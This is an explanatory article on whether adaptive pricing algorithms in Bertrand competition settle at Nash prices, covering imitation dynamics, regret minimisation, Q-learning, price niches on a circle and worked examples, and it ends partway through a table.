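# Do adaptive pricing agents converge to Nash equilibrium or settle into persistent price niches?

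## The pricing game and what it means to converge

Bertrand competition is an economic model of sellers who compete on price. Every seller offers the same good and sets a price, and buyers go to the cheapest seller they can reach. In the basic version, the cheapest seller takes the whole market, and sellers who tie for cheapest split it evenly. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand proposed the model in 1883 while criticising Antoine Augustin Cournot's older account of competition. The standard prediction of Bertrand's model is that two sellers with the same costs are enough to push the price down to roughly what the good costs to supply.

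That prediction concerns sellers who meet once and understand the game. Many sellers, and most pricing programs, meet the same rivals repeatedly, know little about them, and adjust their prices based on what has been profitable so far. Whether such adaptive sellers end up at the predicted price is disputed. In some models and experiments they do, but in others several prices persist side by side, prices rise and fall without end, or everyone settles on one price well above the prediction. One small example can introduce most of the terms needed to tell these cases apart.

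### Undercutting on a grid of ten prices

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. Suppose two sellers have the same marginal cost and charge the same price, well above that cost, so each serves half the buyers. A seller that cuts its price by a cent earns a cent less per unit but doubles its sales. The rival, now without buyers, has the same reason to undercut, and the cuts continue until the margin is too small for another cut to be profitable. Yet real firms often charge well above marginal cost. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this mismatch, which economists call the Bertrand paradox.

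The undercutting stops at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no seller gains by changing only its own. A Nash price is one that sellers charge in a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, and a price above it is supracompetitive.

Actual prices move in steps, so the allowed prices here are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Two sellers have zero costs, and buyers want one unit in total whatever the price. If both sellers charge 1.0, each earns 0.50, and together they cannot do better. But either one could earn 0.90 by charging 0.9.

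Undercutting is still profitable at some lower prices. When both sellers charge 0.3, each earns 0.15, but one that undercuts to 0.2 earns 0.20, so this is not an equilibrium. When both charge 0.2, each earns 0.10. A seller that cuts its price to 0.1 still earns 0.10, and one that raises its price sells nothing, so both charging 0.2 is an equilibrium. Both charging 0.1 is also an equilibrium, because each earns 0.05, no lower price is available, and a seller that raises its price earns nothing. Unequal prices are never an equilibrium here, because the higher-priced seller earns nothing and could earn at least 0.05 by charging 0.1.

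Randomising adds no further equilibria. Suppose the highest price either seller ever charges is 0.3 or more. A seller charging that price makes a sale only when the rival charges it too, and then gets half the market, when one step lower it would get all of it. If the rival never charges that price, the seller earns nothing there and would do better at 0.1. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result that no Nash equilibrium of this game uses a price above the second-lowest on grids of twenty or more steps. The pattern also appears when cost is above zero. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) uses an example from Asker, Fershtman and Pakes with 100 possible prices between 0.01 and 10, where the only Nash prices are 2.0282 and 2.1291, the two lowest above marginal cost.

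The higher of the two equilibria, a shared price of 0.2, is fragile. On the ten-price grid it depends on an exact tie, because each seller earns 0.10 by sharing that price and would also earn 0.10 by undercutting. With a third seller, each earns only 0.067 at 0.2, so undercutting is more profitable. Undercutting is also more profitable when demand falls with price, as in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026), where demand is proportional to one minus the price. Each of two sellers then earns 0.08 at a shared 0.2 but could earn 0.09 by undercutting, which leaves 0.1 as the only Nash price. Learners that "reach Nash" on a grid may therefore have reached either of two neighbouring prices, and the difference matters little.

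A Nash price can also lie well above cost. If buyers see the goods as imperfect substitutes, a small price cut wins over only some of them. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) use logit demand, under which market shares shift smoothly with prices. If every buyer must buy from one of two sellers, the Nash price is c + 2/μ, where c is marginal cost and μ measures how sensitive buyers are to price. Because a price above cost is normal in such a market, it is more useful to compare prices with the Nash price. Researchers often do this on a scale from 0 at the Nash price to 1 at the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit. On the ten-price grid, a shared price of 0.6 scores 0.5 when measured from the upper Nash price of 0.2.

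### Equilibria with a mediator

A seller that follows a mixed strategy picks its price at random, with fixed probabilities and independently of its rivals. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, drops the independence assumption. For example, a mediator might draw a pair of prices from a lottery that both sellers know, and privately tell each seller its own price. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if neither seller, after hearing its price, expects to gain by charging a different one.

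A coarse correlated equilibrium considers fewer ways for sellers to deviate than a correlated equilibrium does. Each seller must decide, before hearing any recommendation, whether to always follow the mediator or always charge one fixed price, and following must be at least as good. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

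Suppose the mediator tosses a coin and recommends 0.1 to both sellers on heads and 0.2 to both on tails. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so neither seller gains by ignoring the recommendation. Aumann observes that any such mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium. Sellers tossing separate coins could not reproduce this mixture, because half the time their prices would differ and the higher-priced seller would sell nothing.

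Now let the coin choose between 0.2 for both and 0.4 for both. A seller that follows earns 0.10 or 0.20, which averages 0.15. Here is what it would earn by ignoring the mediator while the rival obeys:

| Fixed price | Profit when rival charges 0.2 | Profit when rival charges 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
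| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No fixed price earns a seller more than the 0.15 it averages by following the lottery, so the lottery is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a seller told to charge 0.4 knows its rival was told the same, and would earn 0.30 by charging 0.3 instead of 0.20 by obeying.

### How sellers learn and what they can see

The simplest way for a seller to learn is to copy, as in the rule "imitate the best", under which the seller adopts the price that earned the highest observed profit in the last round.

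Regret minimisation uses a seller's own record. External regret is the profit a seller lost compared with the best single fixed price in hindsight. Swap regret is the profit lost compared with the best rule for replacing each price it used with another, such as "charge 0.3 whenever I charged 0.4". These two measures correspond to the two kinds of mediator. Joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria if every seller's average external regret goes to zero, and the set of correlated equilibria if every seller's average swap regret does.

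A Q-learning seller keeps a running estimate Q of what each price is worth, counting future profit. After each round it updates the estimate for the price p that it charged:

Q(p) ← Q(p) + α [profit + δ · max Q − Q(p)]

Here α sets the speed of learning, δ is the weight on the future, and max Q is the highest current estimate. In many pricing studies, the estimates also depend on last round's prices. Nisan and Zerah attribute the difference between Q-learning and regret minimisation to the term weighted by δ. A Q-learning seller can learn that cutting its price today leads to low prices tomorrow, and so decide not to cut it. A regret minimiser rates a price only by what it would have earned against the prices rivals actually charged.

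Other sellers first estimate demand, then charge the price that maximises profit on the estimated curve. If a seller leaves its rivals' prices out of the estimate, and rivals happen to experiment with prices in step with it, the seller can attribute part of their effect on its sales to its own price. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) links this error to prices settling away from the Nash equilibrium.

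Finally, a firm can ask a language model for the next price, giving it written instructions, a market history and sometimes notes the model made earlier. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the wording of the prompt then sets the goal, without the explicit formula for profit or regret that the other rules use.

Sellers also differ in what they observe. Under bandit feedback a seller learns only the profit of the price it charged. Under full information it learns what every price would have earned. Suppose a seller charges 0.5 and sells nothing. With bandit feedback it knows that 0.5 earned zero, and that is all. If it can see that the rival charged 0.4, and knows how buyers choose, it can work out that 0.4 would have earned 0.20 and 0.3 would have earned 0.30. (A copying seller needs something else again, namely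 a view of its rivals' profits.)

In Bichler and colleagues' simulations of the winner-takes-all game, pairs of full-information learners settled near the Nash price within the first 10,000 rounds. Markets made up only of bandit or reinforcement learners took a median of 600,000 rounds.

### What counts as settling down

Sellers on the ten-price grid can settle at a Nash price (0.1 or 0.2) or settle together at another price, such as 0.6.

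A third possibility is that several price niches coexist. A price niche is a price, or a narrow band of prices, whose sellers survive alongside sellers charging clearly different prices. This cannot happen in the basic game, because the higher-priced seller earns nothing. Models with niches therefore change the game, for instance by placing sellers on a map where buyers can reach only the nearby ones.

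Prices may also cycle, with sellers undercutting each other step by step from 1.0 down to 0.2 and then jumping back up. Sellers at different points of a cycle charge different prices at the same time, as they would in niches, so a snapshot can't always distinguish the two, and one has to follow the same sellers over time.

It is harder to decide how long to follow the agents. *AI-Farol* (2026) reports simulations over 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds in which agents decide whether to visit a bar that sets its own price. Only the agents with simple heuristics had settled by round 10. Every other type of agent had at least one pairing with a bar that was still changing at round 1,000. In one pairing, welfare rose from 43.9 at 10 rounds to 46.8 at 100, then fell to 42.1 at 1,000, so anyone who stopped at 100 would have wrongly expected it to keep rising.

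Prices can stay flat for a long time without having converged. They may be in a metastable state, which withstands small disturbances and lasts very long, though a large enough disturbance would move the process to another lasting state. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2011) defines metastability precisely for a noisy learning process in which one player at a time revises its choice and favours options with higher payoffs. A probability distribution over the players' choices is metastable, for a tolerance ε and a time T, if the process stays within ε of it for at least T steps after starting there. The process has a single long-run distribution, but in some games the time needed to get near it grows exponentially with the number of players. The long-run distribution is then nearly useless as a forecast, and the starting point is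 a better guide to where play will be.

In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) had two Q-learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The grid game contains this dilemma. If the only prices are 0.2 and 0.3, two sellers at 0.3 earn 0.15 each, two at 0.2 earn 0.10 each, and a lone undercutter earns 0.20 while its rival earns nothing. Under some settings, the learners cooperated for so long that an outside observer would have called the behavior stable, but the paper's mathematical model of the process shows a metastable phase that eventually ends. Two sellers staying at 0.3 for many thousands of rounds therefore does not show that 0.3 is a resting point.

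In their work on bandit algorithms, Bichler and colleagues distinguish two meanings of convergence. Time-average convergence to a set of prices means that the share of rounds in which sellers charge those prices tends to one. Last-iterate convergence means that the probability of their charging those prices in the current round tends to one. A seller that charges 1.0 in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0.1 in all other rounds, converges to 0.1 in the time-average sense but not in the last-iterate sense.

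Results about regret guarantee less than either, because they concern only how often each combination of prices occurs. If two sellers keep alternating in step between 0.2 and 0.4, the frequencies are exactly those of the coin toss in the table, so play has converged to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet prices never stop moving, and neither seller ever charges the average price of 0.3.

### Why repetition does not settle the answer

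Sellers who meet repeatedly can base today's price on what happened before, which greatly enlarges the set of equilibria. The folk theorems apply when players interact indefinitely and care enough about the future. Roughly, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it can be achieved in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The usual proof relies on threats. Let both sellers charge 1.0 for as long as neither deviates, and 0.1 forever after if one does. Sticking to 1.0 earns 0.50 a round. Undercutting earns 0.90 once and 0.05 in every later round. If a seller values each round's profit at δ times that of the round before, sticking is at least as good when

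0.50 ≥ 0.90 (1 − δ) + 0.05 δ,

that is, when δ is at least about 0.47. Lower shared prices need less patience; for 0.3 the threshold is one third. So with δ at 0.5, sellers can sustain every one of the ten prices on the grid.

The theory allows all ten, so it doesn't help us choose among them. Bichler and colleagues, writing about language model sellers, call it "an existence theory, not a selection theory". The theorem also doesn't explain how sellers who started out knowing nothing about each other would come to adopt matching threats.

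Which equilibrium sellers reach depends on how they learn. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) study players who form beliefs about each other's strategies, test them against observed play and replace those that fail. Players also experiment with new beliefs at random, but less often when their payoffs are higher. As experiments and testing errors become vanishingly rare, the process spends nearly all its time in a set of states called stochastically stable. When all players' experimentation responds to payoffs in the same way, these states come close to the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off player, because that player experiments most and is therefore most likely to disrupt the current arrangement. If one player becomes more prone to experiment at a given payoff, selection can shift towards equilibria that give that player a higher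 payoff, even though the game and its equilibria have not changed.

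## The case that copying successful sellers leads to Nash prices

A seller that copies needs to know little beyond its rivals' prices and profits. It doesn't have to estimate demand or guess what anyone will do next. The argument that such sellers still end up at Nash prices comes from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study how behaviors spread through a population when the more successful ones multiply. The argument is simplest when there are very many sellers.

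### Copying in a large population

Suppose thousands of sellers meet at random in pairs, and each pair plays one round of the ten-price game. Let xᵢ be the share of sellers charging price i, aᵢ the average profit at that price given what everyone else charges, and ā the average profit across all sellers. The replicator dynamics is the rule

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (aᵢ − ā),

under which a price gains sellers when it earns more than the average and loses them when it earns less.

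Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, show how copying produces the replicator equation. Each seller occasionally compares its profit with that of another seller chosen at random. If the other earned more, the seller switches to the other's price with a probability proportional to the difference. The net flow of sellers from price j to price i is then proportional to xᵢxⱼ(aᵢ − aⱼ). Summing these flows over all j gives the replicator equation, apart from a constant that sets the speed.

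If half the sellers charge 0.3 and half charge 0.2, a seller at 0.3 makes a sale only when it meets another at 0.3, so it averages 0.075. A seller at 0.2 earns 0.20 against a seller at 0.3 and 0.10 against another at 0.2, so it averages 0.15. The lower price earns more whatever the mix. When a share x of sellers charge 0.3, they average 0.15x while the rest average 0.10 + 0.10x, so the higher price disappears as sellers copy the more profitable one.

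If every price is in use at the start and the shares of sellers using each price settle down, they settle at a Nash equilibrium. Were they approaching a mix that is not an equilibrium, some price would earn more than the average against that mix and any mix close to it. Since some sellers used that price from the start, its share would keep growing by a steady percentage, so the shares could not be settling.

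Both conditions matter. If everyone charges 0.6, there is no other price to copy, so the price stays there, although even a small group charging 0.5 would start it falling. The shares may also never settle. In a version of rock-scissors-paper where losing lowers the payoff by more than winning raises it, the replicator dynamics spirals away from the only equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund also report that no rule, whether or not it involves copying, reaches equilibrium in every game if it varies smoothly with the game and always moves the population towards better replies.

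### Few sellers and relative profit

In a large population, one seller's price change barely affects the others' profits. With two or three sellers, the effect can be large, and a copying seller compares profits after the change has already reduced what the others earn.

Ania (2005), in *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*, analyses this with a condition that Schaffer proposed in 1988. Suppose all n sellers use the same strategy s, and one of them switches to s′. The strategy s is stable if, for every possible s′,

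π(s | s′, s, …, s) ≥ π(s′ | s, …, s).

The right side is the profit of the seller that switched, and the left side is the profit, in the same round, of a seller that stayed with s and now has one rival using s′. Schaffer's condition thus tests whether the switcher earns more than its rivals, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires that the switcher earn no more than it did when everyone used s. A switch that lowers a seller's own profit can still put it ahead if it lowers its rivals' profits by more. Economists call this spite, even if the seller intends no harm.

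Competition in quantities, known as Cournot competition, shows where this can lead. Let two sellers choose how much to produce, at no cost, and let the price be 12 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium each produces 4 units. Here is what happens if one seller tries a larger output and the other copies whatever earned more:

| Outputs | Price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
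|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first seller loses by moving from 4 units to 5, but the second loses more, so it copies the move. The process stops at 6 units each. A seller that cuts back to 5 earns 5 while its rival earns 6, so it returns to 6. A further increase leaves the price at zero.

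Vega-Redondo proved the general result in 1997 that sellers that compete in quantities and copy the most profitable seller end up where price equals marginal cost, known as the competitive or Walrasian outcome. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2008) explains the mechanism. While the price is above marginal cost, the largest producer earns the most, so the others expand. They contract when the price is below marginal cost, because the smallest producer then loses the least.

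### Stochastic stability

Copying alone cannot select an outcome, because once all sellers choose the same output or price, whatever it is, copying produces no further change. Vega-Redondo's model therefore adds experimentation. In each round, every seller has a small probability ε of ignoring the copying rule and choosing at random.

One can then find the stochastically stable states by counting how many simultaneous experiments it takes to get from one resting point to another. With two sellers and ε = 0.01, exactly one seller experiments about once in 50 rounds, and both experiment in the same round about once in 10,000. As ε shrinks, double experiments become ever rarer relative to single ones. If one experiment is enough to reach a state from anywhere else, and leaving it takes two, the process ends up spending almost all its time there. The competitive outcome has this property. When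 both sellers produce 4 units and one jumps to 6, it earns 12 and its rival earns 8, so the rival follows. When both produce 6, no single experiment raises the price for more than a round.

The result depends on sellers forgetting earlier rounds. *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory* (Alós-Ferrer, 2001) lets sellers remember the previous round as well as the current one. A seller that earned 16 from 4 units and then earns 15 from 5 remembers the higher profit and goes back to 4. With even one round of memory, every output between the Nash and the competitive level can last in the long run.

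The result also depends on sellers having identical costs. Apesteguia and colleagues give one seller a slightly lower fixed cost. That seller can take a small step in any direction and still earn the most, so the others copy its steps away from the competitive outcome as well as toward it. If the allowed outputs are close enough together, every state in which all sellers produce the same output becomes stochastically stable.

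People in the laboratory were less sensitive to cost differences than the theorem predicts. Apesteguia and colleagues had groups of three play a quantity game for 60 rounds. Players saw each other's choices and profits but were not told how profits were determined. The Nash output was 30 and the competitive output was 40. Average output was 34.1 when costs were equal and 34.7 when one player received a fixed bonus, and the most common choice in both cases was 40. The players may have been trying to beat each other instead of copying, which would also explain why the bonus made no difference.

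An earlier experiment helps to reconcile the results for large and small markets. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, put people in populations of nine and regrouped them every round into three markets of three. Some participants saw what their two rivals did and earned, some saw this for people in the same role in the other two markets, and some saw both. A rival's action may look good because it hurt everyone else in the market, including the person who then copies it. A peer's action in another market did not hurt the copier, and in theory copying peers leads to the Nash output, much as in a large population. Average output was 30.3 among those who saw peers, 33.0 among those who saw rivals and 31.7 among those who saw both. These averages are in the predicted order, but copying rivals raised output only about a third of the way from the Nash level of 30 to the competitive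 level of 40.

Sellers in a real market mostly watch their rivals. Copying can lead them to Nash prices only if something about price competition removes the conflict between out-earning rivals and raising their own profits.

### Why copying a price helps the copier

The basic Bertrand game has such a feature: a seller that charges more than the lowest price sells nothing. Suppose two sellers on the ten-price grid charge 0.6 and one moves to 0.5. It earns 0.50 and its rival earns zero. If the rival copies the new price, its profit rises from zero to 0.25. Both sellers then earn less than the 0.30 they started with, but a seller maximising its own profit would also have wanted to stop charging more than its rival.

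Ania proves that if one seller copies the price that earned the highest profit, and the others keep their prices, its profit never falls. The result holds for any number of identical sellers when demand falls with price, the cheapest sellers split the market, every seller must serve all the buyers it attracts, and marginal cost is constant or rising. Ania proves it by checking each situation the cheapest sellers could be in.

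If the cheapest sellers are making a profit, a more expensive seller, which currently earns nothing, gains by copying their price. The same demand is then split among more sellers, so each sells less. Average cost does not rise when output falls, so the margin per unit is at least as large as before and the newcomer also makes a profit.

If the cheapest sellers are losing money, the highest profit in the market is zero, earned by the sellers that sell nothing. A loss-making seller that copies one of those sellers' prices usually sells nothing either, so its losses end. The exception is a seller that was alone at the lowest price and copies the next lowest. It still has customers, but fewer, and they pay a higher price, so it either makes a profit or loses less.

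If the cheapest sellers break even, every seller earns zero profit and all prices tie for best. A seller that copies any of these prices either earns at least zero or gets a smaller share of sales at the lowest price, which may earn it a profit.

A price that meets Schaffer's condition is also a Nash price. Suppose s is such a price and one seller switches from it to s′. The sellers still at s earn at least as much as the switcher, so under imitate the best the switcher may copy them and return to s. Copying never lowers the copier's profit, so the switcher earns at least as much back at s as it did at s′. Therefore, no seller can gain by switching away from s.

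Not every Nash price survives copying. On the ten-price grid, 0.2 is a Nash price for two sellers. But if one of them cuts to 0.1, its rival earns nothing and copies the cut, and both then earn 0.05. If both charge 0.1 and one raises its price, that seller earns nothing while its rival earns 0.10, so the rival doesn't copy the increase. Copying with rare experiments therefore selects 0.1, the lower of the two Nash prices. Ania finds that when prices can take any value and unit cost is constant, the only stable price is equal to unit cost.

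A weakness of the argument is that only one seller changes price at a time. Ania gives an example with four sellers charging 2, 2, 2.5 and 3, where demand is 12 − 2p and producing q units costs q². The two cheapest sellers lose 8 each. If both copy the price of 3, the seller at 2.5 serves the whole market and loses 31.5, nearly twice the earlier combined loss. This doesn't happen if sellers always copy the lowest of the best-earning prices, because all four then charge 2.5 and earn about 1.3 each.

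The proof also depends on sellers copying the top earner. Copying any rival that has stayed in business can lead to prices other than Nash prices.

### Rising costs and a range of Nash prices

When marginal cost rises with output, undercutting becomes less attractive, because the undercutter has to serve the whole market and each extra unit costs more to make. Many shared prices can then be Nash equilibria. In another of Ania's examples, two sellers face demand of 10 − p, and producing q units costs ½q². Every shared price from 2 to about 4.29 is a Nash equilibrium, but only 3.33 meets Schaffer's condition.

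When two sellers both charge 4, each earns 7.5. If one cuts its price to 3.9, it has to produce 6.1 units and its profit drops to about 5.2. But its rival now has no customers, so 5.2 is the higher of the two profits. The rival therefore copies the cut, and each then earns about 7.2. Further small cuts spread in the same way until the price reaches 3.33, where a seller serving everyone would only break even.

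Low prices are unstable for the opposite reason. At a shared price of 2.5, each seller earns about 2.3. If one raises its price to 3, it loses all its customers and earns nothing. The other must then produce all 7.5 units buyers want, and loses about 9.4. Because earning nothing is better than taking that loss, the second seller copies the first's price of 3, and each earns about 4.4.

With more than two sellers, copying leads to a range of stable prices inside the Nash range. The highest stable price is the one at which a single seller serving the whole market would break even, and the lowest is the one at which the remaining sellers would break even if one raised its price. For three sellers with the same demand and costs as above, the Nash prices run from about 1.43 to 4 and the stable prices from 2 to 3.33.

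Alós-Ferrer, Ania and Schenk-Hoppé (2000), in *An evolutionary model of Bertrand oligopoly*, had already found this band by studying the process over time. Their sellers see only the prices charged and the profits made, copy what succeeds and occasionally experiment. In the long run they charge prices within the band and all make a profit. Copying therefore leads to Nash prices here, but it rules out some of them, including the lowest, at which everyone would earn zero. The working-paper version, *An Evolutionary Model of Bertrand Oligopoly* (1998), also covers more sophisticated copying rules. These narrow the range of prices further, and with quadratic costs the outcome is essentially the competitive price, which is 2.5 in the three-seller example.

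### Price competition without winner-takes-all

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the cheapest seller gets all the customers. If goods are imperfect substitutes, an expensive seller keeps some of its customers, and spite can again put a seller ahead of its rival. Suppose each of two sellers has zero costs and sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. The Nash price is 4, and each seller earns 32. If one cuts its price to 3, its profit falls to 30, but its rival's falls to 28. The rival copies the cut, so both prices end up a quarter below the Nash price and each seller earns 27. From there, a seller that changes its price alone earns less than its rival.

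Ania acknowledges this limit, citing a result by Tanaka that the stable price and the Nash price differ when sellers of differentiated products compete on price. These sellers want to match a rival's price cut only partly, but copying makes them match it fully. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) likewise extends Vega-Redondo's competitive outcome to price competition between sellers of complementary products. The Nash result in the basic game therefore depended on the winner-takes-all rule, not on price competition alone.

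### Sellers on a circle

Geography can provide another kind of protection. In *Imitation and price competition in a differentiated market* (2015), Khan and Peeters place at least seven sellers at equal distances around a circle of circumference 1, with buyers spread evenly between them. Each buyer values the good at β and pays τ per unit of distance travelled. Buyers choose the seller with the lowest total of price and travel cost, or buy nothing if every total exceeds β. Sellers have a constant marginal cost c. They see everyone's prices and profits, imitate the best and occasionally experiment.

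Higher travel costs shield each seller more from its neighbours. The table gives the results for ten sellers with β = 1 and c = 0.

| Travel cost τ | Nash price | Long-run prices |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | τ/10 | Nash price only |
| 5 to 6.67 | τ/10 | From (2 − τ/10)/3 up to the Nash price |
| 6.67 to 8.57 | 1 − τ/20 | From τ/15 up to the Nash price |
| 8.57 to 10 | 1 − τ/20 | Nash price only |
| Above 10 | 0.5 | Nash price only |

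In general the boundaries lie at 1/2, 2/3, 6/7 and 1 times n(β − c). The Nash price is always among the long-run prices, and for weak or strong shielding it is the only one. Where there is a range of long-run prices, the sellers do not occupy separate price niches, because they all charge the same price at any given time, and that shared price moves within the range over long periods.

Suppose τ = 7 and there are 1,000 buyers. The Nash price is 0.65, and long-run prices run from about 0.47 to 0.65. At the Nash price, each seller serves 100 buyers and earns 65. If one seller cuts its price to 0.55, it serves about 114 buyers and earns 62.9, while its two neighbours fall to 60.4. If these three were the whole market, the neighbours would copy the cut, as in the example with imperfect substitutes. But the other seven sellers are too far away to lose a noticeable number of customers. They still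 earn 65, so the seller that cut its price copies them and returns to 0.65. When sellers can observe distant sellers, a seller gains nothing by harming its neighbours more than itself, and no single experiment can displace the Nash price.

Two sellers experimenting at the same time can move the market to a new price. Suppose one seller tries 0.60 while its neighbor happens to try 1.0 and loses all its customers. The first seller picks up some of those customers and earns 66.4, more than anyone else, so everyone copies its price. The same coincidence can move the market to any price down to 0.467, where the cheaper seller earns only 65, no more than the others.

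Returning to the Nash price is also difficult. When all sellers charge 0.50, each earns 50. A seller that tries 0.65 raises its own profit to 51.1, but it also sends customers to its neighbours, who now earn 55.4 while still charging 0.50. The seller then copies them and goes back to 0.50. Both prices belong to the long-run set because leaving either one takes two simultaneous experiments.

That obstacle disappears when sellers cannot serve extra customers. In *Imitation by price and quantity setting firms in a differentiated market* (Khan and Peeters, 2013), sellers fix their output in advance along with their price. In the same example, the neighbours would run out of stock and still earn 50, so the seller charging 0.65 would be the most successful and the others would copy it. In this model, the long-run outcome is the Nash equilibrium at every level of travel cost.

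### When sellers see only nearby rivals

So far every seller on the circle has seen every other. Khan and Peeters (2015) find that the results stay the same if each seller misses at most one rival. If sellers see only a limited number of neighbours on either side, the range of prices below Nash disappears. For travel costs between 5 and 6.67 in the ten-seller example, a range from the Nash price up to 0.667 replaces it.

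With τ = 6, for instance, the Nash price is 0.60. Sellers that see everyone end up between 0.467 and 0.60, and sellers with a limited view end up between 0.60 and 0.667.

A price above Nash can survive if each seller sees only its nearest rivals. In this example, all ten sellers start at 0.65, again with 1,000 buyers, so each earns 65.0. One seller tries 0.62 and earns 65.1. If every seller can see this, they all copy the cut and the price starts to fall. If each seller instead sees only three rivals on either side, six copy the cut, forming a block of seven at 0.62. The cut was profitable only because the neighbours charged more, which is no longer true inside the block. Sellers there now earn 62.0, and the two at its ends earn about 63.6. The middle one of the three sellers still charging 0.65 earns 65.0. The sellers that can see it switch back, the block shrinks, and two rounds later all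 ten are charging 0.65 again.

Prices above Nash can therefore persist without threats or an understanding between sellers, because a price cut loses its appeal before everyone has heard about it. An outside observer could easily mistake this for collusion.

Some laboratory evidence exists on markets of this shape, but it doesn't test the theorem very directly. Khan and Peeters discuss an experiment by Apesteguia and Selten in which people competed on price around a circle, with travel costs low enough that the Nash price is the model's only long-run outcome. The participants' prices differed from it. Khan and Peeters suggest this was because the markets had at most five sellers, while the theorem needs seven, and because participants could see only their immediate neighbours.

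## The case that learning from one's own profits leads to Nash prices

Copying rivals requires seeing their profits, which firms rarely publish. But a seller always knows its own profits, and it can check whether other prices would have earned more. Whether these checks bring prices down to the Nash level depends on which other prices the seller considers and how it acts on what it finds.

### External and swap regret

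Let pₜ be a seller's price in round t, qₜ its rival's price, and π(p, q) the profit from charging p against q. After T rounds,

external regret = max over p of Σ π(p, qₜ) − Σ π(pₜ, qₜ),

swap regret = max over φ of Σ π(φ(pₜ), qₜ) − Σ π(pₜ, qₜ),

where φ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each price. "Always charge 0.3" is one such rule, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret. A learner has no regret, of one kind or the other, if that regret divided by T goes to zero.

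The two sellers who alternate in step between 0.2 and 0.4 have no external regret, because neither could have beaten its average profit of 0.15 a round with a fixed price. But either could have raised its average to 0.20 by replacing each 0.4 with 0.3, so each has a swap regret of 0.05 a round.

Keeping external regret low requires randomness. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that any deterministic rule can have regret that never shrinks, because an opponent who predicts each choice can make it the wrong one. A standard remedy is exponential weights, under which a seller charges each price with a probability proportional to (1 + ε)^(U/h). Here U is the total profit the price would have earned so far, h is the most a seller can earn in one round, and ε sets the speed of learning. With k prices, n rounds and ε = √(ln k / n), expected regret is at most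 2h√(ln k / n) a round. On the ten-price grid, where h is 0.9, this bound is 0.027 a round over 10,000 rounds.

Low swap regret is harder to achieve, but Blum and Mansour showed in 2007 how to do it by combining learners that have low external regret. The seller runs a separate learner for each price. The learner for 0.4, for example, chooses what to charge instead of 0.4. The seller then sets the probability of charging each price so that making all these replacements would leave the probabilities unchanged.

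### How mean-based learners discard high prices

In their paper on bandit algorithms, Bichler and colleagues prove that a class of simple learners, called mean-based, ends up at the Nash price or right next to it. A mean-based learner almost never charges a price that would have earned clearly less than another, on average over all past rounds. More exactly, if a price's average profit trails another's by more than a threshold γₜ, the learner picks it with probability at most γₜ, where γₜ shrinks to zero over time.

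The best-known example is Exp3, a version of exponential weights for sellers with bandit feedback. Such a seller doesn't know what the other prices would have earned, so Exp3 estimates it. With profits scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the estimate for the price charged is

1 − (1 − profit) / (probability of charging that price),

and the estimate for every other price is 1. Suppose a price never sells and the seller charges it one round in ten. Its estimate is −9 in that round and 1 in the other nine, which averages to zero, the correct figure. Exp3 favours prices with high total estimates and charges a random price in some small share of rounds.

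The convergence argument starts by eliminating prices that are never the best choice. On the ten-price grid with zero costs and demand equal to one minus the price, a monopolist would charge 0.5 and earn 0.25. A price above 0.5 is never best, because 0.5 earns more if there is any chance that the rival charges 0.5 or more, and 0.1 earns more if there is none. Once both sellers stay at or below 0.5, a seller charging 0.5 can sell only by tying, which earns 0.125, while charging 0.4 would earn 0.24. This eliminates 0.5 too. The same comparison eliminates 0.4 (0.12 from tying against 0.21 from undercutting), 0.3 (0.105 against 0.16) and finally 0.2 (0.08 against 0.09), leaving only the Nash price of 0.1.

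Bichler and colleagues prove that learners go through the same steps by comparing the average profit from each price, without reasoning the steps out or knowing the demand curve or the rival's costs. If the rival has kept to the surviving prices in a large enough share of past rounds, the next price due for elimination has a clearly lower average than some other price. Mean-based learners then almost stop charging it. Eventually, rounds without that price make up a large enough share of the record that the next price's average falls behind too.

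A simple case shows how long this can take. The crudest mean-based rule is to charge whichever price has the best average so far. Suppose two sellers with full information both follow it, after 300 rounds in which both charged 0.5:

| Shared price | Rounds at that price |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 |
| 0.4 | about 100 |
| 0.3 | about 365 |
| 0.2 | about 5,360 |
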